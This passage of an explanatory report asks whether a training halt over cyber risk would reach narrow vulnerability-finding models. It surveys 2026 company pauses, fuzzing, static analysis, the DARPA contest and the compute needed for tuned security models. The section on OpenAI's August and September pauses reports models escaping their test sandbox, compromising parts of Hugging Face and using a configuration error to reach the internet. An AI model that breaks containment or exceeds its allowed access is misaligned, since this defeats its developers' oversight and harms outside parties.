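# Would a halt on frontier AI training for cyber risk reach narrow security models?

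## What would a cyber training halt stop?

A cyber training halt would be an agreement to stop training certain AI models once evidence shows that such models can carry out dangerous attacks on computer systems. As of 4 December 2026, no international halt exists, for cyber risk or any other reason. The nearest precedents are voluntary pauses in 2026 by two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

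The case for a halt is based on the most capable general-purpose models. But much of the routine search for software flaws relies on simpler tools: programs with no trained model, models that finished training long ago, and small models tuned for security work. Whether a halt would affect any of these depends on its wording.

### Models, training and flaws

A large language model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a broad body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that this stage alone can last months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

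Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, where the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the behavior that scores well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop off the frontier when better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever tunes such a model pays only for the tuning, because someone else has already paid for the pre-training. A narrow security model is one trained or tuned mainly for security tasks, such as locating, classifying or fixing flaws. It may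 be small or large.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. For example, a program might copy an incoming message into memory without checking the message's length. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. In this example, it would be a message long enough to spill into neighbouring memory and make the computer run the attacker's instructions. A tool may reliably notice the missing check but be unable to build that message. Security people call a flaw a zero-day when the software's makers do not yet know about it.

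### What starts a halt and what it stops

A halt has a trigger, which is the finding or event that starts it, and a scope, which is the set of models, training runs or developers that must then stop. Drafters have to choose the scope separately from the trigger. A cyber finding could trigger a halt whose scope is set by a compute threshold, a capability test or a list of named developers, so a halt on AI training for cyber risk would not necessarily stop all the training that creates that risk.

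Suppose several governments agree that if an official tester confirms that a model has broken into well-protected systems unaided, every training run above a set compute threshold must stop the next day. The tester confirms this, and the big laboratories shut down their largest runs. Meanwhile, a five-person security firm is fine-tuning a downloaded open-weight model on a few rented chips, using several thousand examples of flawed code. The rule applies only to runs above the threshold, and the firm's run uses a tiny fraction of that compute, so it continues even though the model's only purpose is to find vulnerabilities and AI that does this is part of the reason for the halt.

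If the halt applies to a list of developers, the firm can also keep training unless it is on the list. If the halt depends on a capability test, no one will know whether it covers the firm's model until someone tests it. A model that only flags suspicious functions might well stay below a threshold written for complete attacks, while one that builds working exploits might reach it. All three versions restrict training, so the firm can keep running models it has already trained unless the text also restricts use.

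The firm breaks no rule by fine-tuning its tool. A laboratory would break one if it hid a giant run in an undeclared data centre or, under a sensibly written text, if it split the run into pieces to keep each below the threshold. Inspections, chip registers and penalties work against such cheating, but they would not stop the firm, because the text does not cover its tool. Stopping the firm would require changing the text. The problem with narrow security models is mostly one of coverage, and it would remain even if every party complied perfectly.

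### OpenAI's pause in August

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first restricted the use of its models rather than their training. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed jobs to resume one at a time under new controls.

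On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to grade dangerous abilities. Earlier models had reached only "High". OpenAI paused the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, but it did not stop all work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

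On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had instituted a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued because OpenAI wanted them to provide evidence that its safeguards worked before the large run went ahead.

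According to that post, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra "or cyber models", and extended them to all other cyber-related workloads. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research jobs stayed paused until they could meet the tougher standard. The requirement therefore depended partly on subject matter, and a small model for security research could have been paused too. But this was much less than a ban, because work could continue with better isolation and tighter network limits, and the requirement applied only to OpenAI.

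OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after most of these events were over. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The designation meant that OpenAI now believed the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already restarted the large RL run on 28 August. The designation did not stop any training then under way, but it came with safeguards and a plan for release.

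That order of events is slightly at odds with OpenAI's own policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further mitigations. OpenAI would presumably say that it had already paused on suspicion and had the mitigations ready when the finding became firm. Either way, a cyber trigger backed by a Critical finding produced a short, partial stop. The stop also affected some smaller experimental training runs, which OpenAI was still holding back on 1 September, after the large run had resumed.

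### The September pause

OpenAI stopped again within weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so it started on 20 September.

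This pause went further than the one in August because it covered internal use as well as training. As OpenAI worded it, the pause still applied only to the most capable models. Some AI security work continued while frontier training was paused. OpenAI used the time to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of its own defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software relies on. The Straits Times reported that an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a vulnerability, but had not released a new version.

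### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights (its parameters) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

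Smaller-scale work continued here too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that Anthropic has not halted smaller internal research, which will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) also reports that such research continues. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

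That last point comes from a hostile critic, Tech Trenches. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts, so no outsider can check the delay. The objection is fair, and it would apply to most voluntary pauses. But the same critic points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to the pre-training of a new frontier base model. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and the critic concludes that Anthropic probably did delay something.

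Anthropic's delay is a weaker precedent for a cyber halt than OpenAI's August pause, because no cyber finding prompted it. It is useful mainly for its scope. OpenAI's pause applied to reinforcement learning, which is post-training, while Anthropic's delay applied to the pre-training of a single model. A general rule modeled on Anthropic's delay would not cover any fine-tuning, regardless of who did it or why.

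Under a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. UA.News notes that work on safety, compliance and security remains permitted. Unlike the first measure, this one applies according to the purpose of the work, so a project to build a better vulnerability finder could perhaps claim the exemption. Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt, and Tech Trenches also makes this complaint.

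### From company pauses to a common rule

Neither company was trying to stop AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. Anthropic once made a firmer promise, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled this back in February 2026.

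Business Standard found on 1 December that the European Union's AI Act and newer laws in California and New York require measures such as risk assessments, published safety frameworks and incident reports, but that none of them creates a global authority over frontier development or limits how fast models may improve. In an open letter quoted and endorsed by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

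Current proposals show what a common rule might cover. Draft treaty texts use compute figures. Amodei wants legislation, and UA.News reports that he considers either a cap on the computing power companies devote to expanding AI capabilities or a ban on training and deploying models above a certain capability level without matching safeguards. He prefers the ban and would let a regulator set the thresholds.

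OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing a "cap" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise in steps as their safety methods improved. They suggest measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, although OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity on general text is also a poor guide to a specialist model's abilities, because a model tuned to find one kind of flaw could score badly and still be very good at finding that flaw.

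## Which tools find software vulnerabilities, and which of them need a trained model?

Finding and fixing a vulnerability involves several jobs, and different tools do them. For example, the missing length check from the last section could occur in a small program for a networked thermometer. The program receives messages from other machines. Each message begins with the length of its text, and the program copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space without checking that they fit.

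Someone first chooses which code to examine. In a program with 400 source files, the file that handles incoming messages is a better place to start than the one that draws the display, because strangers control its input. The next step is detection, which here means noticing that the program copies a message without checking its length. The flaw is still only a suspicion, since an earlier function may already reject long messages. To confirm it, a tester sends a message with a stated length of 200 bytes and watches whether the program writes past the 64 bytes reserved for it.

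Severity depends on who can send that message. A flaw that anyone on the internet can trigger is urgent, and one that requires the administrator's password is much less so. The patch is a single line that refuses any length above 64. Finally, the tester rebuilds the program, resends the message that broke it and runs the ordinary tests to see whether legitimate messages still get through. (A patch that refused every message would also stop the crash.)

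Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divides the work in much the same way and adds exploit construction as a possible extra job. Fort argues that a bigger model helps far more with some of these jobs than with others. His company, AISLE, sells a system that finds and patches flaws.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer finds flaws by running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. It needs a fuzz target (also called a fuzzing harness), a short piece of code that passes each input to the function being tested. It usually also needs a special build of the program, with counters that record which branches of the code run and a sanitizer that stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Without the sanitizer, a 70-byte message copied into a 64-byte buffer might overwrite six unused bytes, and the program would keep running with no sign of the flaw.

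The usual kind is the coverage-guided fuzzer, which works in a loop:

1. Pick an input from a stored collection, which starts with a few ordinary messages.
2. Change it a little, for example by flipping some bits or repeating a chunk.
3. Run the program on the result and record which code it reaches.
4. If it reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.
5. If the program crashed, save the input as a report. Then start again.

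Step 4 greatly reduces the guessing. Suppose the thermometer accepts a message only if the first two bytes each have one particular value, and it checks them one after the other. Guessing both at random takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 256 attempts to get the first byte right. The program then runs one step further, so the fuzzer keeps that input and needs about 256 more attempts for the second byte, or about 512 in total. After that, the fuzzer only has to raise the length above 64.

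None of this uses machine learning. A fuzzer finds only flaws that its fuzz target can reach and that make the program visibly misbehave. If the thermometer let any stranger reset its password, the program wouldn't crash, so the fuzzer wouldn't report the flaw. A fuzzer also does badly when a nearly correct input gets no further into the program than a random one. For example, if messages arrive compressed, almost every random change makes the message invalid, and the program discards it immediately.

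Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested standard fuzzers on 63 flaws that the organisers of a US government contest had planted in real open-source software. They ran the fuzzers in parallel for up to six hours per fuzz target and repeated the exercise three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have stricter formats and many of the flaws make a program hang or run out of memory. Some of the missed flaws were behind compression or web-address encoding. In a PDF library, one easily triggered hang kept recurring and stopped the fuzzer from reaching deeper flaws. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs or a different fuzzer might have found more.

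### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. In the thermometer program, an analyser would mark the network read as a source (a place where outside data enters) and the memory copy as a sink (an operation that is dangerous with the wrong data). It would then trace the length number through each assignment and function call, and report the path if the number could reach the sink without first going through a comparison that limits it.

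This method works on code that no test ever reaches, which is a big advantage over fuzzing. It also needs no trained model, only hand-written rules for each kind of source and sink. It doesn't report flaws that fit none of those rules. It can also lose track of data where a program decides only at run time which function to call, as curl, a common tool for transferring data, does near two of the flaws planted in it.

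False positives, reports of a vulnerability where there is none, are the bigger problem in practice. Fort gives an example from a standard set of web security exercises. A program makes a list of a fixed word, the user's input and another fixed word, in that order. It deletes the first item and then uses the second of the two that remain, which is the other fixed word, so the user's input never reaches the database. An analyser that treats the whole list as contaminated will still report a vulnerability, and someone will have to read the code to dismiss it.

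### Adding a language model

Language models now do several jobs that used to need a programmer, including writing fuzz targets. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016. Google (2024) reported that the service had used AI-generated or AI-improved fuzz targets to find 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. SC Media reported that all 26 discoveries used code-bison, an existing model on Google's cloud platform, and that the improved system extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 new lines of code across 272 projects. The repository for Google's framework now lists 30 bugs. Once the model has written a target, the fuzzer can run it for years without calling the model again.

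Models also write starting inputs for the fuzzer. If a thermometer accepts only compressed messages, a model can read the decompression code and write a short script that produces a properly compressed but overlong message. The fuzzer then varies that message. Zhang and colleagues read the teams' code from the government contest and found that six of the seven finalists used models in this way.

A model can also rank files by how exposed they look and then read the promising ones. Five of the contest's finalists combined models with static analysers and lists of risky functions to find suspicious code. Models can filter out false alarms too, though not very reliably. The organisers sent the teams 13 static-analysis reports, five of them false. Of the teams that relied mainly on a model's judgement, one classified 10 correctly and another 9. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, endorsed a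 report only when a crash or patch of its own seemed to match it, but it still endorsed two false ones.

Models add most when drafting patches, since neither a fuzzer nor an ordinary static analyser writes a fix. Patches are also the hardest part to check. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to a simpler patching agent. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's to be wrong. Some suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. Others blocked one route to the flaw but missed the rest. In the thermometer example, such a patch would check the length of messages arriving over Wi-Fi but not of those arriving by cable.

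In all these cases, the model had finished training before anyone used it on the code. New training happens only when someone builds or tunes a model for one of these tasks.

| Job | No machine learning | Already-trained model | What new training could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Lists of risky functions | Ranks files by exposure | A model tuned to rank code |
| Detecting the flaw | Fuzzer, static analyser | Reads code, writes fuzz targets and inputs | A model tuned to spot flawed functions |
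| Confirming it | Running an input under a sanitizer | Writes an input to trigger the flaw | A model tuned to write such inputs |
| Judging severity | A person, with a scoring guide | Drafts an assessment | A model tuned to classify flaws |
| Patching | A person | Drafts the fix | A model tuned to fix code or find context |
| Testing the patch | Rebuild, rerun, fuzz again | Reviews the change | A model tuned to review patches |

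A training halt touches only the last column, and finished tools stay in service unless it also restricts use.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

These figures come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second.

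Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real C and Java projects, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Some challenges covered a whole codebase, while others covered only a recent change. The organisers made most of the flaws by hand so that they could not have been in any model's training data. An input that triggered a flaw earned one or two points and a patch earned three to six, with deductions for inaccurate submissions.

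Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so older accounts show lower percentages. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom competed, later counted 25 of these.

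DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any single success, including a judgement on someone else's report, so $152 is not the cost of finding one vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates, so the average probably includes many repeats. The last-placed team alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 and found 43 flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw with patching included. That is still well below the larger rewards companies pay human researchers, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

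All seven finalists paid for commercial models, and about 94% of the money they spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. One finalist, Trail of Bits, avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-range ones would be enough if it broke the problem into small enough pieces. It still spent $20,600 on Anthropic's models, slightly more than the winner did.

Two teams tuned their own open-weight models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model with about three billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to train it to identify the code that someone fixing a flaw would need to see. A much larger general-purpose commercial model then wrote the patch. Such context made a large difference in an earlier trial, where an off-the-shelf patching agent produced code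 that compiled in 5 of 20 attempts without two key definitions and in 18 of 20 with them.

This is weaker evidence against narrow models than it looks, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every team $50,000 in credits, so the teams had little reason to save money by tuning a small model. Zhang and colleagues add that tuning was uncertain and costly, and that suitable training data was hard to get. Team Atlanta also lost training time because of late rule changes.

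The contest shows that a team could get far by fuzzing with very little help from a model. A university team called 42-b3yond-6ug built its search around fuzzers and conventional program analysis, and used models only for side tasks such as writing starting inputs. It spent about $1,100 on models, against Team Atlanta's $29,400, and came second for finding flaws, with 70.1 points to Team Atlanta's 79.6. It lost most of its patching points because of a software bug and finished sixth overall. The comparison somewhat overstates how well fuzzing works, because the organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to trigger in order to test patching, and several rival systems broke down partway through.

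Language models were most useful on the harder flaws. Plain fuzzing had missed 29 of the 63 flaws, and the finalists found 22 of those. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to language models, which could work out a file format from the source code or build an input that met a series of conditions. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code, so the models had far less to read. At Team Atlanta, the component with the largest model budget produced 84 of the 118 inputs that triggered a flaw and passed the organisers' checks, although it also did a lot of conventional fuzzing and the surviving logs are incomplete.

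After the final, DARPA paid the teams to try their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### OSS-Fuzz in 2026

OSS-Fuzz is a better guide to what people can afford every day than a contest with donated credits, because it runs all the time and has found tens of thousands of bugs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google has now connected it to CodeMender, an AI agent from its research laboratory Google DeepMind.

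The fuzzer still finds the vulnerabilities. When it crashes a program, the service passes the crash details and the relevant source code to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and drafts a patch. The service then compiles the patched program, checks that the crash no longer occurs and runs the project's tests. For now, a Google engineer also reviews every patch before the project's maintainers see it. The patches cover only memory errors in C and C++, which include the thermometer flaw.

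Kilian and Ingram give two reasons not to use a model for the search as well. Scanners built purely on AI agents often raise many false alarms, whereas a fuzzer reports a bug together with an input that demonstrably breaks the program. Even without the false alarms, scanning large codebases continuously with frontier models would be too expensive for most projects. Google benefits from praising its own service, but it also sells frontier models, so the point about cost goes partly against its interests.

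Under a training halt, Google would lose only the chance to give CodeMender a newly trained model.

### Is discovery moving away from frontier models?

Some people in the security business say that finding flaws no longer depends on the newest and largest models. Techzine cites OpenHack, a free set of agents from the Dutch security company Hadrian, to support this view. Hadrian divides the search into specific scenarios, assigns each part of a program to an AI "expert", and has a separate agent check the findings. Hadrian says the method found hundreds of issues within hours in open-source applications, about a dozen of which the Dutch government uses. Techzine concludes that a breakthrough in security does not require models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

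OpenHack, however, is poor evidence that people can do without the big laboratories, because they normally run it on those laboratories' products. It runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or Cursor. It will work with any model, though, and Hadrian may well be right that good organisation makes up for a weaker one.

Fort similarly argues that the harness, the software that chooses a model's targets, gives it tools and checks its results, matters more than the model. He has practical experience to draw on, since AISLE has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities. AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, and Fort says the best results came from other developers' models. Those could have been small models or another company's frontier models. His tests of small models, which a later section examines, began after someone had picked out the relevant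 code.

The security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, and commercial ones did best overall, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But one of the two most capable was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and another open model, DeepSeek 3.2, handled basic tasks for less than $0.70 each. Forescout sees attackers and defenders choosing a model based on the task's difficulty and the price.

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models such as Mythos to let builders simplify the elaborate systems of 2025 and leave more of the work to the model. If so, the most ambitious searches will depend more on frontier models, even as routine scanning gets cheaper.

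So the claim is only partly right. Fuzzers and static analysers never needed frontier models, and cheaper models can now do some of the code reading. But every finalist in DARPA's contest used commercial models, and so did AISLE. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which Trail of Bits used in the contest in 2025, are well behind the frontier of December 2026. Systems like these need the laboratories to keep selling access to existing models. They could work without the next training run, although a better model would probably help them find more flaws.

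## How are narrow security models built, and how much compute do they take?

A developer who wants a new model for one of these jobs can train a small one from scratch, continue an existing model's training on security text, train it to imitate a stronger model, or let it practise on tasks that a program can mark. Many projects combine these methods. For example, Alibaba's security laboratory built XekRung with continued training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to its *XekRung Technical Report* (2026).

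### Training from scratch

The oldest method is to train a neural network, starting from random parameters, to label functions as vulnerable or safe. The developer collects thousands of short functions and labels each one, often by taking the code from before and after a security fix. A program converts each function into a form the network can process, such as a sequence of symbols or a graph that links each variable to the places that use it. The network predicts labels for a batch of functions, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right labels more likely, then repeats this with the next batch. The developer then tests the network on functions that were left out of training.

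*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews these detectors and finds them too small for complex functions and poor at handling new programming languages or new kinds of flaw. They also learn shortcuts. If every safe function in the training data has one more "if" statement than its vulnerable version, a network can score well by looking for "if" statements. It might then label the thermometer program safe because the program contains a check, even if nothing checks the length of the message.

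A developer could instead train a full language model from scratch on security alone, but this would save little compute. The model would still have to learn ordinary English and several programming languages to follow an argument about a flaw, and learning those takes most of the compute in pre-training. All the language models below therefore start from a base model, an already-trained model that the developer specialises.

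### Continued training on security text

In continued training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), as it did in pre-training, but on text from one field. A well-documented example is Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco built from Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*).

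Most of the work went into preparing the training text. A crawler started from security websites, followed their links and gathered more than four terabytes of raw pages. The team chose not to filter an existing web collection because the usual filters for clean English remove descriptions of vulnerabilities, which are full of code and abbreviations. A list of about 800 security terms let through too many irrelevant pages, so the team trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that a cheap Google model had labelled. The team then removed duplicate paragraphs and personal details, and repeated some of the best material on attackers' methods. This left 5.1 billion tokens, about 0.6% of the original data, and the team used 99% of them for training.

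Foundation-Sec-8B outperformed its base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on some security tests but not all. It matched descriptions of vulnerabilities to the correct category 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the base model. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 71%, which is a tie with Foundation-Sec-8B given how much the scores varied between trials. On multiple-choice questions about threats, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 66% and the base model 62%. It did no better than the base model on one other security quiz, slightly worse on another, and about two points worse on a test of general knowledge.

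None of these tests measured whether the model could find a flaw in code, and Kassianik and colleagues say they didn't design it for coding. On its own, the model would be more useful for classifying a reported flaw than for discovering one. Cisco later used it as the starting point for a model that reasons before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that model.

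### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In VulnLLM-R, a university project, those outputs are written analyses of code. Nie and colleagues built the model as follows:

1. They collected about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++ code from public datasets, roughly half of them vulnerable. The safe samples included ordinary functions as well as patched ones, because a model that saw only patched ones learned a shortcut.
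2. They asked two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to analyse each sample eight times, and kept the shortest analysis that reached the right verdict.
3. Where every attempt failed, they added a written hint about that kind of flaw and asked again. The 73 hints produced about 30% more usable data.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the analyses without the hints, and then on shorter summaries by DeepSeek-R1.
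5. They fine-tuned it again on recordings of OpenAI's o3 examining real projects, so that it would learn to look up other functions when it needed them.

The student became better than both of its main teachers at labelling functions, partly because the third step gave it correct analyses that the teachers could not produce unaided. VulnLLM-R also beat o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although both date from early 2025 and are far behind today's frontier models.

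The comparison favoured VulnLLM-R, since most of the test samples came from the same datasets as its training data. Nie and colleagues point out that it did well on Java without any Java training, but all the Java samples came from Juliet, a collection of artificial exercises, and the training data included Juliet's C and C++ exercises. The paper also reports two different F1 scores for Java, 0.870 in one table and 0.849 in another. F1 combines the share of reports that are right with the share of flaws found, and 1 is perfect. The stronger evidence is that the team found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in live software by using VulnLLM-R with a program that retrieved the relevant code.

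FineSec shows that distillation can need very little equipment. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain and label the flaw in a piece of code, describe a realistic setting for that code, and write a short new example with the same flaw. A check then discarded examples that did not compile or contained too much irrelevant code.

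The student models had between one and eight billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them with QLoRA, a method that compresses the base model, leaves its parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This let them use 16-gigabyte Nvidia T4 chips, which were cheap and old even in 2025. They settled on 500 training steps.

On real code, most of the models rose from about 50% accuracy to about 60%, and the best, a version of Mistral 7B, reached 73%. GPT-4o scored 53%. These figures are hard to interpret because 71% of the samples in the full dataset were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would score 71% on it. Wei and colleagues tested only 30 types of flaw, though, and that subset may have been more balanced. They also report that FineSec found nine undocumented vulnerabilities, but one of these is "Code Structure Complexity", which sounds more like a style problem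 than a vulnerability. FineSec is good evidence that distillation takes little compute, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models are useful.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and old security fixes provide one. The developer takes a project as it was just before a fix and notes which files the fix changed. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three small Cisco models trained on tasks of this kind. The model is told what type of flaw to look for, runs up to 15 rounds of commands to search and read files, and names the files it suspects. A program compares its answer with the list of files the fix changed. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training favours the better-scoring ones.

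Reinforcement learning can't get started if every attempt scores zero, because no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing. The base models, from IBM's Granite family, scored close to zero because they couldn't use the search commands properly. Cisco therefore began with distillation, fine-tuning the models on data that came mostly (about 85%) from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

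Nie and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on VulnLLM-R, but it made the model worse. The model got full marks on a vulnerable sample only if it named the exact type of flaw, and it was trained on the hardest samples, which the teacher models had got wrong. It drifted towards labelling everything safe, and Nie and colleagues suspect this was the less risky answer under their scoring. Cisco's scoring discouraged its model from stopping too early and reporting no flaw.

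### Estimating the compute

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, which in many models means all of them. When a model reads a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Text that the model reads three times counts three times in D.

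Foundation-Sec-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Cisco trained it on 99% of 5.1 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.05 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Meta had already trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,000 times as much.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would take 21 hours to do Cisco's share and about seven years to do Meta's. Vijay and colleagues put the rent for an H100 at $2 to $4 an hour, so renting the eight chips for Cisco's share would cost roughly $340 to $670. That excludes staff, failed runs and the work on the data.

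Distillation can take even less compute. VulnLLM-R was trained on about 13,000 samples, none longer than 32,000 tokens, so one pass through the data would have taken at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. FineSec's token count is unknown, but training an eight-billion-parameter model for 500 steps, with 16 examples of 2,000 tokens each per step, would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training a 10-million-parameter detector from scratch on a billion tokens takes less still, at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

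These are rough figures. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a seven-billion-parameter model reading 32,000 tokens at once, this could add around 40%. Methods like QLoRA skip about two of the six operations, because the training program doesn't calculate adjustments for fixed parameters. But to save memory, Wei and colleagues had the program repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, which adds back roughly two operations.

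A bigger omission is the compute used to produce the training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. VulnLLM-R's two main teacher models have about 37 billion and 32 billion active parameters, and together they generated 16 analyses of each sample. If all the analyses were equally long, generating them took around 25 times as much compute as one pass of training the student model. Nearly all the compute in such a project could therefore go into running models that already exist.

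Reinforcement learning takes compute for generating text as well as for training, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Cisco also compared the model's choices with those of an earlier version, to stop it drifting too far. That makes about ten operations per parameter for each token: two for writing, two for the comparison and six for learning. On these assumptions, 100,000 attempts of 16,000 tokens each would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a three-billion-parameter model. The run would take longer than that figure suggests, because a model writes one token after another and the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

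Nie and colleagues say reinforcement learning needs substantially more compute than distillation. It can still need little compared with pre-training. Cisco used one eight-chip server for each stage of training Antares. Vijay and colleagues don't give the running time, but a full month on that server at 40% of peak speed would be about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-8B.

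### What "small" can mean

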